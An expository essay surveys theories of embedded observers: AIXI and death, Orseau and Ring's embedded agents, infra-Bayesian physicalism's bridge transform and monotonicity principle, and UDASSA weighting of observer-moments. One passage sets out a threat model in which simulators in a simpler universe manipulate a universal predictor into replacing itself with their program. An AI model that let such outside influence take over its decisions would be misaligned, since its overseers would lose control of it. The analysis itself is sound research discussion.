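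An agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions, so "death" is a natural name for the end of its percepts. For an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense provably has the same value as entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. The agent can therefore take death into account without having a concept of death or of a body.

Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to which plan is best, but it can when death has a fixed value of zero. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment will avoid an action that means certain death if rewards are never negative. If all rewards are negative, it will choose such an action whenever one is available.

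An observer who has to learn treats survival as evidence of safety. Suppose that the inhabitants of one possible world die with probability 10 per cent a day, and that another world produces the same percepts without the risk. The observer gives the two worlds equal weight at first. After the observer has survived 30 days, the risky world's weight relative to the safe world's has fallen to 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The observer's estimate of the risk of dying the next day has fallen from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, even if the real risk is still 10 per cent.

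This inference is reasonable, though Martin and colleagues find it counterintuitive. If each world started with a thousand observers, all of them would survive in the safe world and only about 42 in the risky one, so most survivors would be right to feel safe. They also prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the danger tends to zero along the course of action it takes, although nobody in a world with a constant daily risk lives long enough to reach that limit. This is a claim about an observer's beliefs, and it doesn't imply subjective immortality, the idea that no observer ever experiences an end.

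AIXI may also go on believing that other actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues therefore say that it learns it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. For example, an agent that stands near a cliff and never jumps has the same experience whether jumping would be fatal or harmless, so it never gains any evidence that jumping is safe.

This reply refutes the claim that a universal predictor can't represent the end of its data, but it doesn't show that the predictor will expect the end at the right time. Some of the missing probability comes from programs that compute forever without producing more output, and nothing guarantees that more programs stop producing output when an anvil is falling toward the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its authors know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to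 match the chance of death.

In that paper, Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance about which continuation will occur, and value each plan by the worst way of distributing that probability. If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, and each plan has the same value under both readings.

The two readings can lead to different choices when every reward is positive. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that number as its reward. The first reward is weighted by a half, the second by a quarter, and so on. Each choice of 2 carries a 50 per cent chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every remaining step,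 which raises the value of always choosing 2 to 4/3. The agent should therefore choose 1 if stopping means death and 2 if it means ignorance, but we can't determine which reading is correct from the observation string alone.

### Observers that the world computes

A more radical approach is to start with the world and put the observer inside it. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau explains that any program we run on a computer is part of the world and, more importantly, that the world computes it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) reaches this picture in two steps. It first lets the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory, while an unlimited outside device still does the agent's computing. It then removes the device.

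At that point the separate channels for actions and observations disappear too. All that remains is a sequence of states of the agent, each of which the environment produces from the earlier ones. If *h* is the sequence so far and π a possible next state, the value of *h* is

*V*(*h*) = the sum over all π of ρ(π | *h*) × (γ *u*(*h*π) + *V*(*h*π)).

Here ρ gives the probability that the environment produces π, *u* measures how good the resulting history is, and γ sets how much that moment counts. The best agent is the starting program that gives the highest value among those no longer than a chosen length.

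Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like Cai's but much larger. The agent begins as a square of cells and scores 1 for each moment that a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so a good starting square has to produce defences. The agent may soon drift away from its original cells, and it may no longer have a clear boundary. Orseau and Ring say their framework allows a formal discussion of where an agent ends and what it means for one to die, but they leave both questions open.

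This places the observer's computation in the world, as Bensinger asked, but it leaves the observer with no observation string from which to infer anything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the framework provides no way to calculate ρ, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

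*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the agent as an automaton with designated regions for input, output and internal state, inside an environment that can simulate any algorithm. The paper proves that the size of the internal state limits the agent's capacity, so such an observer can't do the unlimited computation that Solomonoff induction requires. The model still doesn't explain how to get from the data back to the world, which Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes as the problem of using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework for reasoning about which programs the universe runs, is one attempt to solve this problem.

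### Which failures are theorems?

In a post introducing his paper with Hutter, Wyeth (2025) says that he looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and couldn't find one. Wyeth and Hutter therefore examine the most obvious repair, applying the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts so that both come from the same source. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

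The convergence theorem covers only computable sources, but the agent's actions are not computable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst possible actions. In the simplest world they study, each percept just repeats the last action, which a person would notice almost immediately. Yet they show that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero. The probability ordinary AIXI gives it always stays above a fixed level greater than zero, because "repeat the action" is one of its hypotheses and keeps its weight.

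This theorem does not establish the anvil problem, because the harmful sequences of actions are ones that no program could generate, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Unexpectedly, if we rescale the probabilities as Solomonoff did, the predictor learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

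Another repair enlarges the class of hypotheses until it includes the agent. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, and it answers randomly where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. An AIXI equipped with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can be part of one of them. Its hypotheses can then include the true source, which researchers call containing a grain of truth, and the usual convergence results apply. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) covers the case of several players, where each player's beliefs must include the others.

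*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to build agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. Each hypothesis is a universe that includes the agent. A universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one whose agents are all different, just as many observers can share one world program. So the prior leads an agent to treat its own behaviour as evidence about how others will behave. Including the agent in the universe removes the barrier between predictor and world that Bensinger objected to. But the agent still receives its history as a list of actions and percepts already marked as its own, so it doesn't have to discover which physical events those actions and percepts are.

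Wyeth applies a similar agent, self-reflective AIXI, to a robot that cleans up nuclear sites. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back in, planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them. The self-reflective version can learn from experience that it acts badly in those rooms.

However, an agent that has to predict itself may not trust itself. Wyeth gives the example of an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but a swimmer who isn't sure they would swim once in the water may stay on the shore and never find out. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough self-trust makes the agent nearly optimal, but he has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. He also ignores all limits on computing power,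 so even a corrected theorem would not cover an observer whose brain has to fit inside the world it is modelling.

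## Asking which programs the world runs

In Orseau and Ring's framework, the world computes its observers, but an observer has no way to infer a theory of that world from its data. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) tries to provide a way to do this. They drop Hutter's observer program. Their hypotheses describe a universe from no one's point of view, and the same mathematical rule determines for every hypothesis which computations that universe runs.

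The observer is one of these computations, a program that takes everything it has observed and done so far as input and returns the next action. If a hypothetical universe runs that program on the input "red room", the hypothesis predicts that the observer will see a red room. This depends on defining what it means for a universe to run a program, which is an old difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses, for example, what distinguishes a genuine computer from a rock.

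### Sets of probabilities

In infra-Bayesianism, the theory of belief that Kosoy and Appel build on, an observer's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy explained why in a 2022 interview on episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Suppose an observer receives one bit a day, and the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule while the odd-numbered bits are a mystery. A single prior has to give the odd bits some probability, such as one half for each value. If a third of them are 1s, and no hypothesis in the prior covers this, the observer can fail to learn the rule for the even bits as well.

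A set can contain every distribution under which the even bits obey the rule, whatever the odd bits do. The observer then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. It would turn down any bet on an odd bit that could lose money, because the loss is certain under some distribution in the set. Averaging the distributions would produce a single prior again, with the same problem.

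Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. An observer inside the world can hardly avoid it, because the observer can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself. It can use a set to commit to the regularities it knows about and leave the rest open.

The mathematics also needs the convention that the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and that a set containing a distribution also contains every smaller version of it, down to the one that is zero everywhere.

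### Uncertainty about physics and about arithmetic

An observer can know a program's code and still be unsure what it will print. Kosoy and Appel represent this uncertainty with tables, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. One table might list 63 as the result of 7 × 9, and another might list 42. Most tables are wrong, but an observer who hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which ones. The tables also assign outputs to programs that never finish, which is harmless because nothing the observer sees could contradict those outputs.

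A hypothesis is then a set of distributions over pairs of a table of results and a complete physical history. Suppose you run a program on a computer without knowing whether its output will be 0 or 1. You don't know what the screen will show either, but you are confident that it will match the output. Your hypothesis therefore allows the pairs (output 0, screen 0) and (output 1, screen 1), with any probabilities, and excludes the other two.

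Each hypothesis can describe physical histories in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, without mentioning anyone's sensory data.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy's informal criterion is that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program given a different output. The bridge transform makes this exact by adding a third item to each pair, the set *α* of all tables of results that the physical world does not rule out. If every table in *α* gives the same output for a program, the world runs that program. A smaller *α* therefore means the world determines the results of more programs.

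Let Θ be a hypothesis. Its bridge transform is the set of all distributions over triples (*y*, *α*, *x*), where *y* is the true table and *x* the physical history, that meet two conditions:

1. The true table *y* always belongs to *α*.
2. Take any rule that replaces tables with tables. Apply it to *y*, leave *α* and *x* alone, and discard every triple whose new table is not in *α*. The probabilities that remain for the pairs (*y*, *x*) must form a distribution in Θ.

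Under the second condition, we can alter mathematics in any way the physical world does not rule out, and the hypothesis must permit the result.

For the program that prints 0 or 1, suppose the output is 0, the screen shows 0, and the program isn't running, so that *α* contains both outputs. If we change the output to 1, we keep the changed triple because 1 is in *α*. But it pairs output 1 with a screen that shows 0, which the hypothesis excludes, so the original triple fails. If *α* contains only 0, the same change takes us outside *α*, so we discard the changed triple and nothing violates the condition. Only the original triple in which *α* contains just 0  
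passes, so the world must be running the program.

If we unplug the screen, it is blank whatever the output is. Changing the output from 0 to 1 then gives another pair that the hypothesis allows, so the program doesn't have to be running.

A faulty screen that shows the correct bit 90 per cent of the time falls between these cases. We can think of it as showing the program's output with probability 80 per cent and otherwise showing a random bit, which is correct half the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability that the program isn't running equals the overlap between the screen's probability distributions for the two possible outputs. Here the overlap is 20 per cent.

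Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then combine the results, because the order of these steps also affects whether a program counts as running. Suppose you don't know whether a crossed wire makes the screen show the opposite of the program's output. In both cases the screen depends on the program, so the program runs. But if you average the two hypotheses equally before applying the transform, the screen may show 0 half the time regardless of the output, and the program no longer has to be running.

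The definition may still change. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies it to physics, calls the framework "somewhat tentative". The paper also describes it as unnatural to allow every possible rule for replacing tables, since a table is a list of outputs of separate programs.

### Is the world running 2 + 2?

The transform gives useless answers if the observer has ordinary probabilities for the results of programs. Take a program that adds 2 and 2, a computer with a blank screen, and a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to the answer 4. The program counts as not running only if the hypothesis allows us to change the answer to, say, 5. The hypothesis excludes 5, so the program counts as running even though nothing physical depends on it. Kosoy says in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that if you ask whether the universe is running 2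 + 2, the answer is always yes.

An observer can sensibly ask whether the world is running a program only if it leaves the program's result completely open. Assigning the result a single probability isn't enough. Suppose the observer gives the outputs 0 and 1 of an unknown program a probability of one half each. If the program might not be running, we can change the output from 0 to 1 in the cases where it isn't running. This raises the total probability of 1 above a half, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. With Knightian uncertainty, the set of allowed distributions includes distributions with every possible probability of 1, so the altered distribution is still in the set.

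This makes a supposedly physical fact depend on what a hypothesis assumes about mathematics, which is awkward for a theory meant not to privilege any observer. Kosoy and Appel reply that an observer who has learned a result is part of the universe, so the universe now contains a record of it, and other observers who know this should agree. This reply works for calculations that someone has done, but not for a hypothesis that assumes a result nobody has computed. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether the facts about which programs run are fully objective.

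### Finding oneself in a universe

To test a hypothesis, the observer checks whether the hypothetical universe runs the observer's own program. The observer imagines two outputs the program could give on seeing a red room, such as raising the left hand and raising the right. If the universe would differ between the two cases, then the universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room. An observer whose responses left no physical trace, even in its own brain, would not have to exist in that universe.

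This requires observers to know their own source code. A computer program can obtain its code by a standard trick called quining, but people don't have the code their brains run. Kosoy answers that a person can follow a written procedure that refers to its own text. That may be good advice for reasoning, but it locates the procedure rather than the person following it.

The theory also distinguishes real memories from planted ones. An observer's history is real if the universe ran the observer's program on every earlier stage of it. A simulation of you that starts with a ready-made past fails this condition, but dreamless sleep doesn't break it, because the next input continues the sequence from where it stopped. The observer takes responsibility only for what it does after a real history, since it couldn't learn anything if it had to doubt all its memories.

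The bridge transform is a better test than the weaker one that let the counting string beat all of physics, though it looks similar because the universe only has to run the observer on the data, not print them. The counting string's digits would be the same whatever the observer's program did, so nothing in the string has to be running the observer. The bridge transform thus supplies the criterion for an inhabitant that Schmidhuber's formula lacked.

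Schmidhuber's "Great Programmer" is harder to exclude, because that machine actually runs the observer on every possible input. Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence in most cases. If everything happens whatever the observer does, no action is better than any other. This is a reason to disregard such a universe when making decisions, but it doesn't make it improbable.

Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory assigns each course of action the same value as the older framework does when there is a clear boundary between observer and environment and nothing else simulates the observer. Quantum mechanics has been a harder test. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she expected to recover all its normal predictions without a multiverse, but *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later found counterexamples to exact agreement. It proves a looser agreement,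 in which the theory assigns near-certainty to the observer having a very likely experience and allows a very unlikely one to be absent. The same observer can also exist with several different histories, so the article describes the result as a form of many-worlds theory.

### The saving from a simpler bridge

Kosoy's main objection to predictors like Solomonoff's is that they need many bits to describe the bridge between physics and their own inputs. She and Appel think the bridge probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter's low estimate for an observer's location left out the senses, and a rule that turns a quantum wavefunction into the pixels of one camera may well be long, though nobody has calculated its length.

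An expensive bridge distorts the choice between hypotheses. Kosoy credits the argument to Paul Christiano, with a later exposition by Mark Xu. Imagine a universe with fairly simple laws and intelligent inhabitants who want to influence ours. They work out that someone here will build a powerful predictor, and they simulate the data it will receive. They write these data somewhere that is very easy to specify in terms of their basic physics, such as a row of electron spins. The predictor now has two explanations of its observation string:

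- our laws of physics, with a long bridge to the pixels of its camera
- the other universe's laws, with a short bridge to the electron spins.

Both programs fit the data perfectly. If the second is 100 bits shorter overall, it is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as probable. The predictor becomes practically certain that it is in a simulation, and the simulators can decide what it expects to happen next. They might make it predict that a disaster will happen unless it replaces itself with a program they designed. The prediction is false in our universe, but the predictor would find this out only after replacing itself.

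The simulators need the predictor to make only one mistake, and they can choose when it happens. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it only guarantees that a bridge of 1,000 bits causes at most about 1,000 extra mistakes.

The argument has several uncertain steps. The simulators have to identify this predictor among all those they could simulate. If they write out many data streams, the bridge must also specify which one to read. Their universe must have laws short enough to preserve the saving. Kosoy says the argument sounds absurd at first but becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it. The argument does at least identify a real bias, which we can see without any simulators.

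Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description of the robot's data, so a program that follows ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, and then changes a constant of nature, is only slightly longer than one that always follows ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss the idea that covering the camera could change a constant of nature, because in terms of particles and fields a covered camera is an extremely complicated event of no special importance.

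In the physicalist theory, changing the constant would require a modification of physics that picks out this camera, which takes many bits. The simulation hypothesis also loses the advantage of a shorter bridge, because neither universe needs a bridge and each has to run the observer's program on the data received so far. Kosoy and Appel claim only that such simulations are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the truth, not that they are impossible or even improbable. A universe with shorter laws than ours would presumably keep the advantage those laws give it.

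This approach may not save all the bits that the bridge required, because a hypothesis has to link its physics to the results of programs, and that link may include part of the old bridge. Kosoy says that the observer can start with a prior that allows any link or none, and learn the right one from evidence. But in 2021 she and Appel still listed a natural counterpart of Solomonoff's prior among the things to be defined, and without one we can't count the bits each approach needs.

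The comparison also depends on what the observer first assumes about its place in the world, and the new theory replaces one such assumption with another. Expressing the physicalist prior in the older framework requires writing out the observer's source code, so a sophisticated observer of the older kind gives physicalism a low probability. Kosoy and Appel point out that their physicalist, in turn, gives a low probability to a strict division between itself and the world.

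### Nothing can be worse than nothing

The physicalist observer values universes according to which programs they run and what those programs output. In the 2021 version of the theory, the observer can never prefer that a program not run, a strange consequence that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

Suppose an observer cares only about the experience of being in a red room and that of being in a green room. Writing *L* for how bad an outcome is, the principle requires

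*L*(neither) ≥ *L*(red only) ≥ *L*(both), and *L*(neither) ≥ *L*(green only) ≥ *L*(both).

This holds even if the green room is a torture chamber. For a selfish observer, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy is never bad, while for an unselfish one the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. But most people can imagine a life, or a world, that is worse than none.

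The principle follows because the bridge transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. The unplugged computer in the earlier example doesn't have to be running its program, but it might be. A description in terms of atoms may reveal computations that a description in terms of tennis balls leaves out, and there could always be a finer description. An observer who plans for the worst case and dislikes a program must assume that the program is already running somewhere, so nothing the observer does can make a difference.

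*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates the point with an extreme example. An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it supposes that quarks already contain countless copies of this torture. If another identical copy adds little or no badness, the agent has little reason to avoid creating one. But it doesn't suppose that quarks contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, since that would be good, so it chooses the torture to get the ice cream.

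The essay attributes the problem to infra-Bayesianism in general. Kosoy replies that the principle follows only if one also assumes, as the physicalist theory does, that any program might be running somewhere. That seems right, but the theory needed the assumption to keep its conclusions consistent as descriptions become more detailed. In 2021 she and Appel had considered several responses, including that humans aren't the kind of reasoner the theory describes and that one should accept the consequences. Accepting them would be very hard to justify given the ice cream case.

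*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the transform. The "conservative" version keeps only the distributions in which the physical world settles as little as possible, then restores the alterations that the second condition requires. Roughly, a program runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. An observer can now conclude that nobody is being tortured inside a quark, and can prefer worlds where this is true.

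Under the conservative transform, learning more can contradict an earlier conclusion. Suppose a universe has one possible physical history and a program has two possible results, 1 and 2. An observer who knows nothing about the result concludes that the program isn't running. If the observer then adopts the more specific hypothesis that the result is 1, they conclude that the program is running, although the physical history hasn't changed. In the original version, the observer would first have concluded only that the program might not be running, so there would have been no conflict. Kosoy and Appel expected that giving up this kind of consistency would damage an observer's ability to learn. Nobody has yet shown whether it does, and the 2025 post calls the lack of a theory of learning the biggest hole in the framework.

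### What happens to the physical world

The theory gives a clearer meaning to some claims about things nobody can observe, such as the claim that the photon continues to exist after it passes beyond our reach. The universe keeps running the computation that determines the photon's path if the photon continues, and stops running it if the photon vanishes. The two hypotheses differ in which programs run, so an observer can care which is true.

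But the theory uses the physical histories only to work out which programs run, and then discards them. Filan asked Kosoy to compare a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates classical physics with a classical universe containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. She agreed that the kind of observer her theory describes can't prefer one to the other if they run the same computations. Such an observer values a simulated tree as much as any other tree, and doesn't care whether the universe consists of strings or quarks. Kosoy has since renamed the framework "formal computational realism", and says it could even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless until it is combined with beliefs about computation.

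## Weighing moments of experience, copies and quantum branches

Kosoy and Appel dropped the observer program because they thought it would take too many bits. An older proposal keeps it and uses its length to give a weight to every observer-moment, which is one brief stage of one observer's experience, treated as a pattern of information. Moments that shorter programs can produce get more weight.

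The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list for people interested in the view that all possible universes exist. Finney, who argued against solipsism on similar grounds, developed it there. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano came up with the same idea in 2011 and then credited Dai.

UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the universal prior. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that, under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should think of your present moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments. The weights are the selection probabilities.

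### From worlds to moments

A world with an *n*-bit program weighs about 2⁻ⁿ. The simplest rule gives a moment the full weight of the world that contains it. Dai (1998) considered this rule and three others in *possibilities for I and Q*, but discarded it immediately because most of the weight would go to worlds that do nothing but count. Another rule divides each world's weight equally among its moments, but the results then depend heavily on what qualifies as an observer. The rule that became UDASSA applies the universal prior directly to the string that encodes the moment.

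Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, sets out the formula. If the world program has *n* bits and the observer program has *m* bits, then

contribution of a world to a moment = 2^(−(*n* + *m*)).

The moment's weight is the sum of these contributions over every place it occurs in every world. If someone has tossed a coin and you haven't looked at it, your present moment is the same whether the coin landed heads or tails. Your moment is also the same in a world that differs from ours only in a distant galaxy, and in a good enough simulation. Finney concludes that we are living in all of these worlds.

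He starts from moments because you can't be mistaken about having this experience now, whereas your memories could be false and your surroundings fake. In the discussion that followed, Patrick Leahy objected that being an observer is a process. He thought an isolated instant of brain activity could no more be aware of itself than a horizontal slice through a brain could. Stathis Papaioannou replied that a moment is just a short period of experience, perhaps 100 to 500 milliseconds. He said that dividing experience into moments doesn't commit us to a theory of consciousness, any more than using clocks commits us to a theory of why the Earth turns.

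This is a fair defence of the word, but the formula gives weight to any copy of the pattern, including one that isn't doing anything. The proposal grew out of a question about such copies. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, imagined one computer running an artificial mind and a second computer that copies the first one's state after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, the second computer adds nothing, but if it depends on information, the copy doubles the weight. Dai leaned towards information, because nobody had a formal definition of what it takes to run a computation. On that view, as Finney noticed at the time, a detailed enough X-ray of your brain would add to the weight of the moment it recorded. This is hard to accept, because people who think a computer could be conscious don't usually think its backup disk could be.

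Jacques Mallah replied to Dai in *The implementation problem* (1999) that we have no definition of when a physical system contains the right information either. The observer program partly provides one. A system contains a pattern to the extent that a short program can read the pattern out of it, so a system can contain a mind to a greater or lesser degree.

### How many bits does it take to find a brain?

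Finney estimated that picking out a brain-sized piece of space in the visible universe takes about 300 bits. This fits the earlier figure of about 330 bits for one cubic metre and one second. For a ten-centimetre cube and a tenth of a second, that figure rises to about 340 bits.

After finding the brain, the observer program also has to read it. Finney imagined the world program's output as a description of events at the Planck scale, the smallest length that has a clear meaning in physics. At that scale, a single neuron would be as big as a galaxy, and the observer program must identify which faint changes amount to a neuron firing. Finney thought the whole observer program could still be under 1,000 bits long. Writing out the experience as a pattern of brain activity would take gigabytes or more, and one gigabyte is 8 billion bits.

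The figure of 1,000 bits is almost certainly too low. It leaves about 660 bits, or some 80 characters of text, to define a neuron in terms of fundamental physics. But Finney's conclusion holds even if his estimate is far too low. An observer program a million times as long as he thought would have a billion bits, which is only an eighth of a gigabyte. Hutter's 160,000 bits for the laws of physics are negligible on this scale.

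A fairer rival would compress the experience instead of writing it out in full. Finney had already considered several rivals in *Information content of the brain* (1999). He used two estimates for the brain's contents, 10¹³ bits to describe the connections in the cortex and 2 × 10²⁷ bits to describe every molecule. For sensory input, he estimated vision at ten times the data rate of television and multiplied by five to include the other senses, which gives about 10¹⁸ bits over 70 years.

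| Program for one human lifetime | Rough length in bits |
|---|---|
| A list of every state of the brain | 10³⁹ |
| A simulated brain with a table of everything it senses | 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A simulated universe with a table of all its random events | more than 10¹⁰⁰ |
| A simulation of every quantum branch, with a template for finding the brain | 10¹³ to 2 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is so long because Finney was then looking for the brain by its contents. The template had to describe a brain, so a real universe clearly needed a shorter program than a faked one only if brains contained little information. The main improvement in the 2005 version is that it uses coordinates instead, which removes the template. It also leaves out quantum branches, which Finney treated as a separate problem.

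### Crystals and encrypted minds

Like Hutter's counting string, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves the observer program to do all the work of picking out an experience. Finney estimated the counting program's length at about 100 bits, but specifying which number encodes your present experience takes as many bits as the experience itself, so under UDASSA the counting program adds almost nothing to the experience's weight. Even if the observer program computes the number from the laws of physics, the ordinary pair of programs outweighs this pair by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰, because the counting program's 100 bits add length without helping to specify the experience.

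Philosophers have a similar puzzle about physical objects. The atoms in a crystal vibrate in so many ways that we could always choose some of the vibrations to match the pattern of activity in a given brain. If having the right pattern is enough for a mind, every crystal seems to have every mind. In a January 1999 reply to the list, Finney uses a vat of water instead. A region of water the size of a neuron contains billions of molecules, and billions of collisions happen there in the time a neuron takes to fire. If we ignore all but a few of the collisions, those few can match the firing of your neurons exactly.

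Finney argues that choosing which collisions in the water to ignore would require something like a full simulation of the brain, all of which would have to go into the observer program. For a gigabyte of experience, the water would contribute around 2^(−8,000,000,000) of the weight of its world. A real brain's contribution is reduced by only the few hundred or few million bits needed to find and read the brain.

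I find this the most convincing result of the approach. It explains why the crystal seems irrelevant without needing a list of materials that can and can't support a mind. The approach has drawbacks, though. The 1999 post *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* calls it promising, but points out that it brings multiple universes into the theory of consciousness and gives up a standard premise of computational theories, that it doesn't matter what a computer is made of. It also relies, as usual, on a reasonable universal machine, not one with a short built-in code for your present brain state.

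The wiki page *UDASSA* applies the same reasoning to a thought experiment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to Andy Drucker. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone here, the computer seems to be shuffling meaningless strings. According to the wiki page, the observer program can find the key and the computer, then decrypt the mind. If specifying each location takes 300 bits, the encrypted mind has about 2⁻³⁰⁰ of the weight of an unencrypted one. This estimate may be much too low, since an observer program has unlimited time and could try every possible key. A crystal is different because no key to it has ever existed.

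### Large brains and thick computers

Finney tentatively accepted that moments of experience in large brains have more weight than those in small ones. If a brain has 1,000 times the volume, there are only a thousandth as many places to choose between, so its address is ten bits shorter and its moments have about 1,000 times the weight. Moments in slow brains also have more weight than those in fast ones, because a moment that lasts longer takes fewer bits to locate in time.

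This would be bad news for people who hope to upload their minds to tiny, fast computers. If the computer has a millionth of the brain's volume and runs a million times as fast, the address of each moment is 40 bits longer and its weight falls by a factor of a trillion. Papaioannou asked whether this loss of weight would give the people in the computer severe headaches or turn them transparent like ghosts. Finney answered that losing 90 per cent of one's weight would be, to a first approximation, like doing something with a 90 per cent chance of being fatal. Papaioannou replied that nobody would notice anything as long as one copy remained.

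Dai had made much the same point in a 1999 reply to Finney, writing that "you can't directly experience your measure", where "measure" is their word for weight. This makes the comparison with death doubtful. The comparison also involves some double counting. The fast computer produces a million times as many moments in each hour, so the higher speed lowers the weight of each moment but doesn't change the total weight of an hour's experience. We would need a reason to care about the weight of each moment instead of the total.

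Christiano used the effect of size as an argument for the theory. In his example, a computer with circuits two atoms thick runs a simulation of you. It is then split into two computers with circuits one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation. If the thick computer counted the same as a thin one, the split would double the number of experiences that matter. But it is hard to say when the doubling would happen, because the two layers might have been able to run separately all along, or they might still touch or compare results every second. Under UDASSA, this question doesn't arise, because two observer programs of equal length can read the thick computer, one for each layer. The thick computer already counts double, so splitting it doesn't change the total.

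The drawback is that a thicker computer counts for more even if it doesn't split. Dai, who had given up the theory by then, asked Christiano to imagine living on the two-atom computer and having to choose between moving to a thinner one and letting a coin toss decide whether to shut the simulation down. The theory seems to imply that these are equally bad, but most people would move to the thinner computer without hesitation.

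One reply is that an observer program could find the computer at an early stage and then follow it, instead of using a set of coordinates. Suppose the two-atom computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads. With coordinates, the mind has twice as much weight after tails as after heads, so it should expect tails with probability 2/3, which is absurd. A program that follows the computer needs almost no extra bits to keep following it after the layer falls off, so the odds stay even. If the computer splits into two working halves, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow. Each half then has half the original weight, so the total is unchanged.

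This gives better answers in every one of these cases, but we can't choose which program to use, because the weight is a sum over all programs and the shortest ones dominate it. A program that follows a computer needs a rule for recognising the same computer as its atoms come and go. If this rule takes 50 bits more than a set of coordinates, the program contributes only 2⁻⁵⁰ as much to the weight of a single moment, and the programs that use coordinates still determine the odds. The result may be different for a whole lifetime, because a program that follows one brain doesn't need a new address for every moment. So the reply works well for long observation strings and less well for the isolated moments that UDASSA was supposed to weigh.

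### Easily described places

Things other than size can also shorten an address. An observer next to a black hole, at the tip of a gigantic iron arrow, or at a time with a round number might be easier to specify than one in an ordinary place. In the wiki page's example, nothing nearby is special, but if coordinates start from some natural origin, a person closer to it has a shorter address, so your weight could change as you walk through a park.

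The theory needs some inequality of this kind to handle an infinite universe. Dai (1999), in an exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite set of separate cases. The probabilities must add up to 1, but equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity, and zeros would add up to zero. The only solution Dai saw, in a passage that Bostrom quotes, was to assume that you are more likely from the start to be near the centre. Weighting by description length does this automatically. If every address marks its own end, the weights of all the addresses add up to at most 1, however many there are.

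The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined UDASSA at length in 2021, grants that this is a real advantage but thinks the inequality is very hard to believe in ordinary, finite cases. Suppose God creates a million identical people called Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and the shortest observer program finds a Joe by his room number in binary. Carlsmith uses a machine that reads three symbols, 0, 1 and a blank, so each extra digit divides the weight by three. Ten is 1010 in binary, which has three more digits than 1, so each Joe should think he is 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if souls were drawn to the lower numbers.

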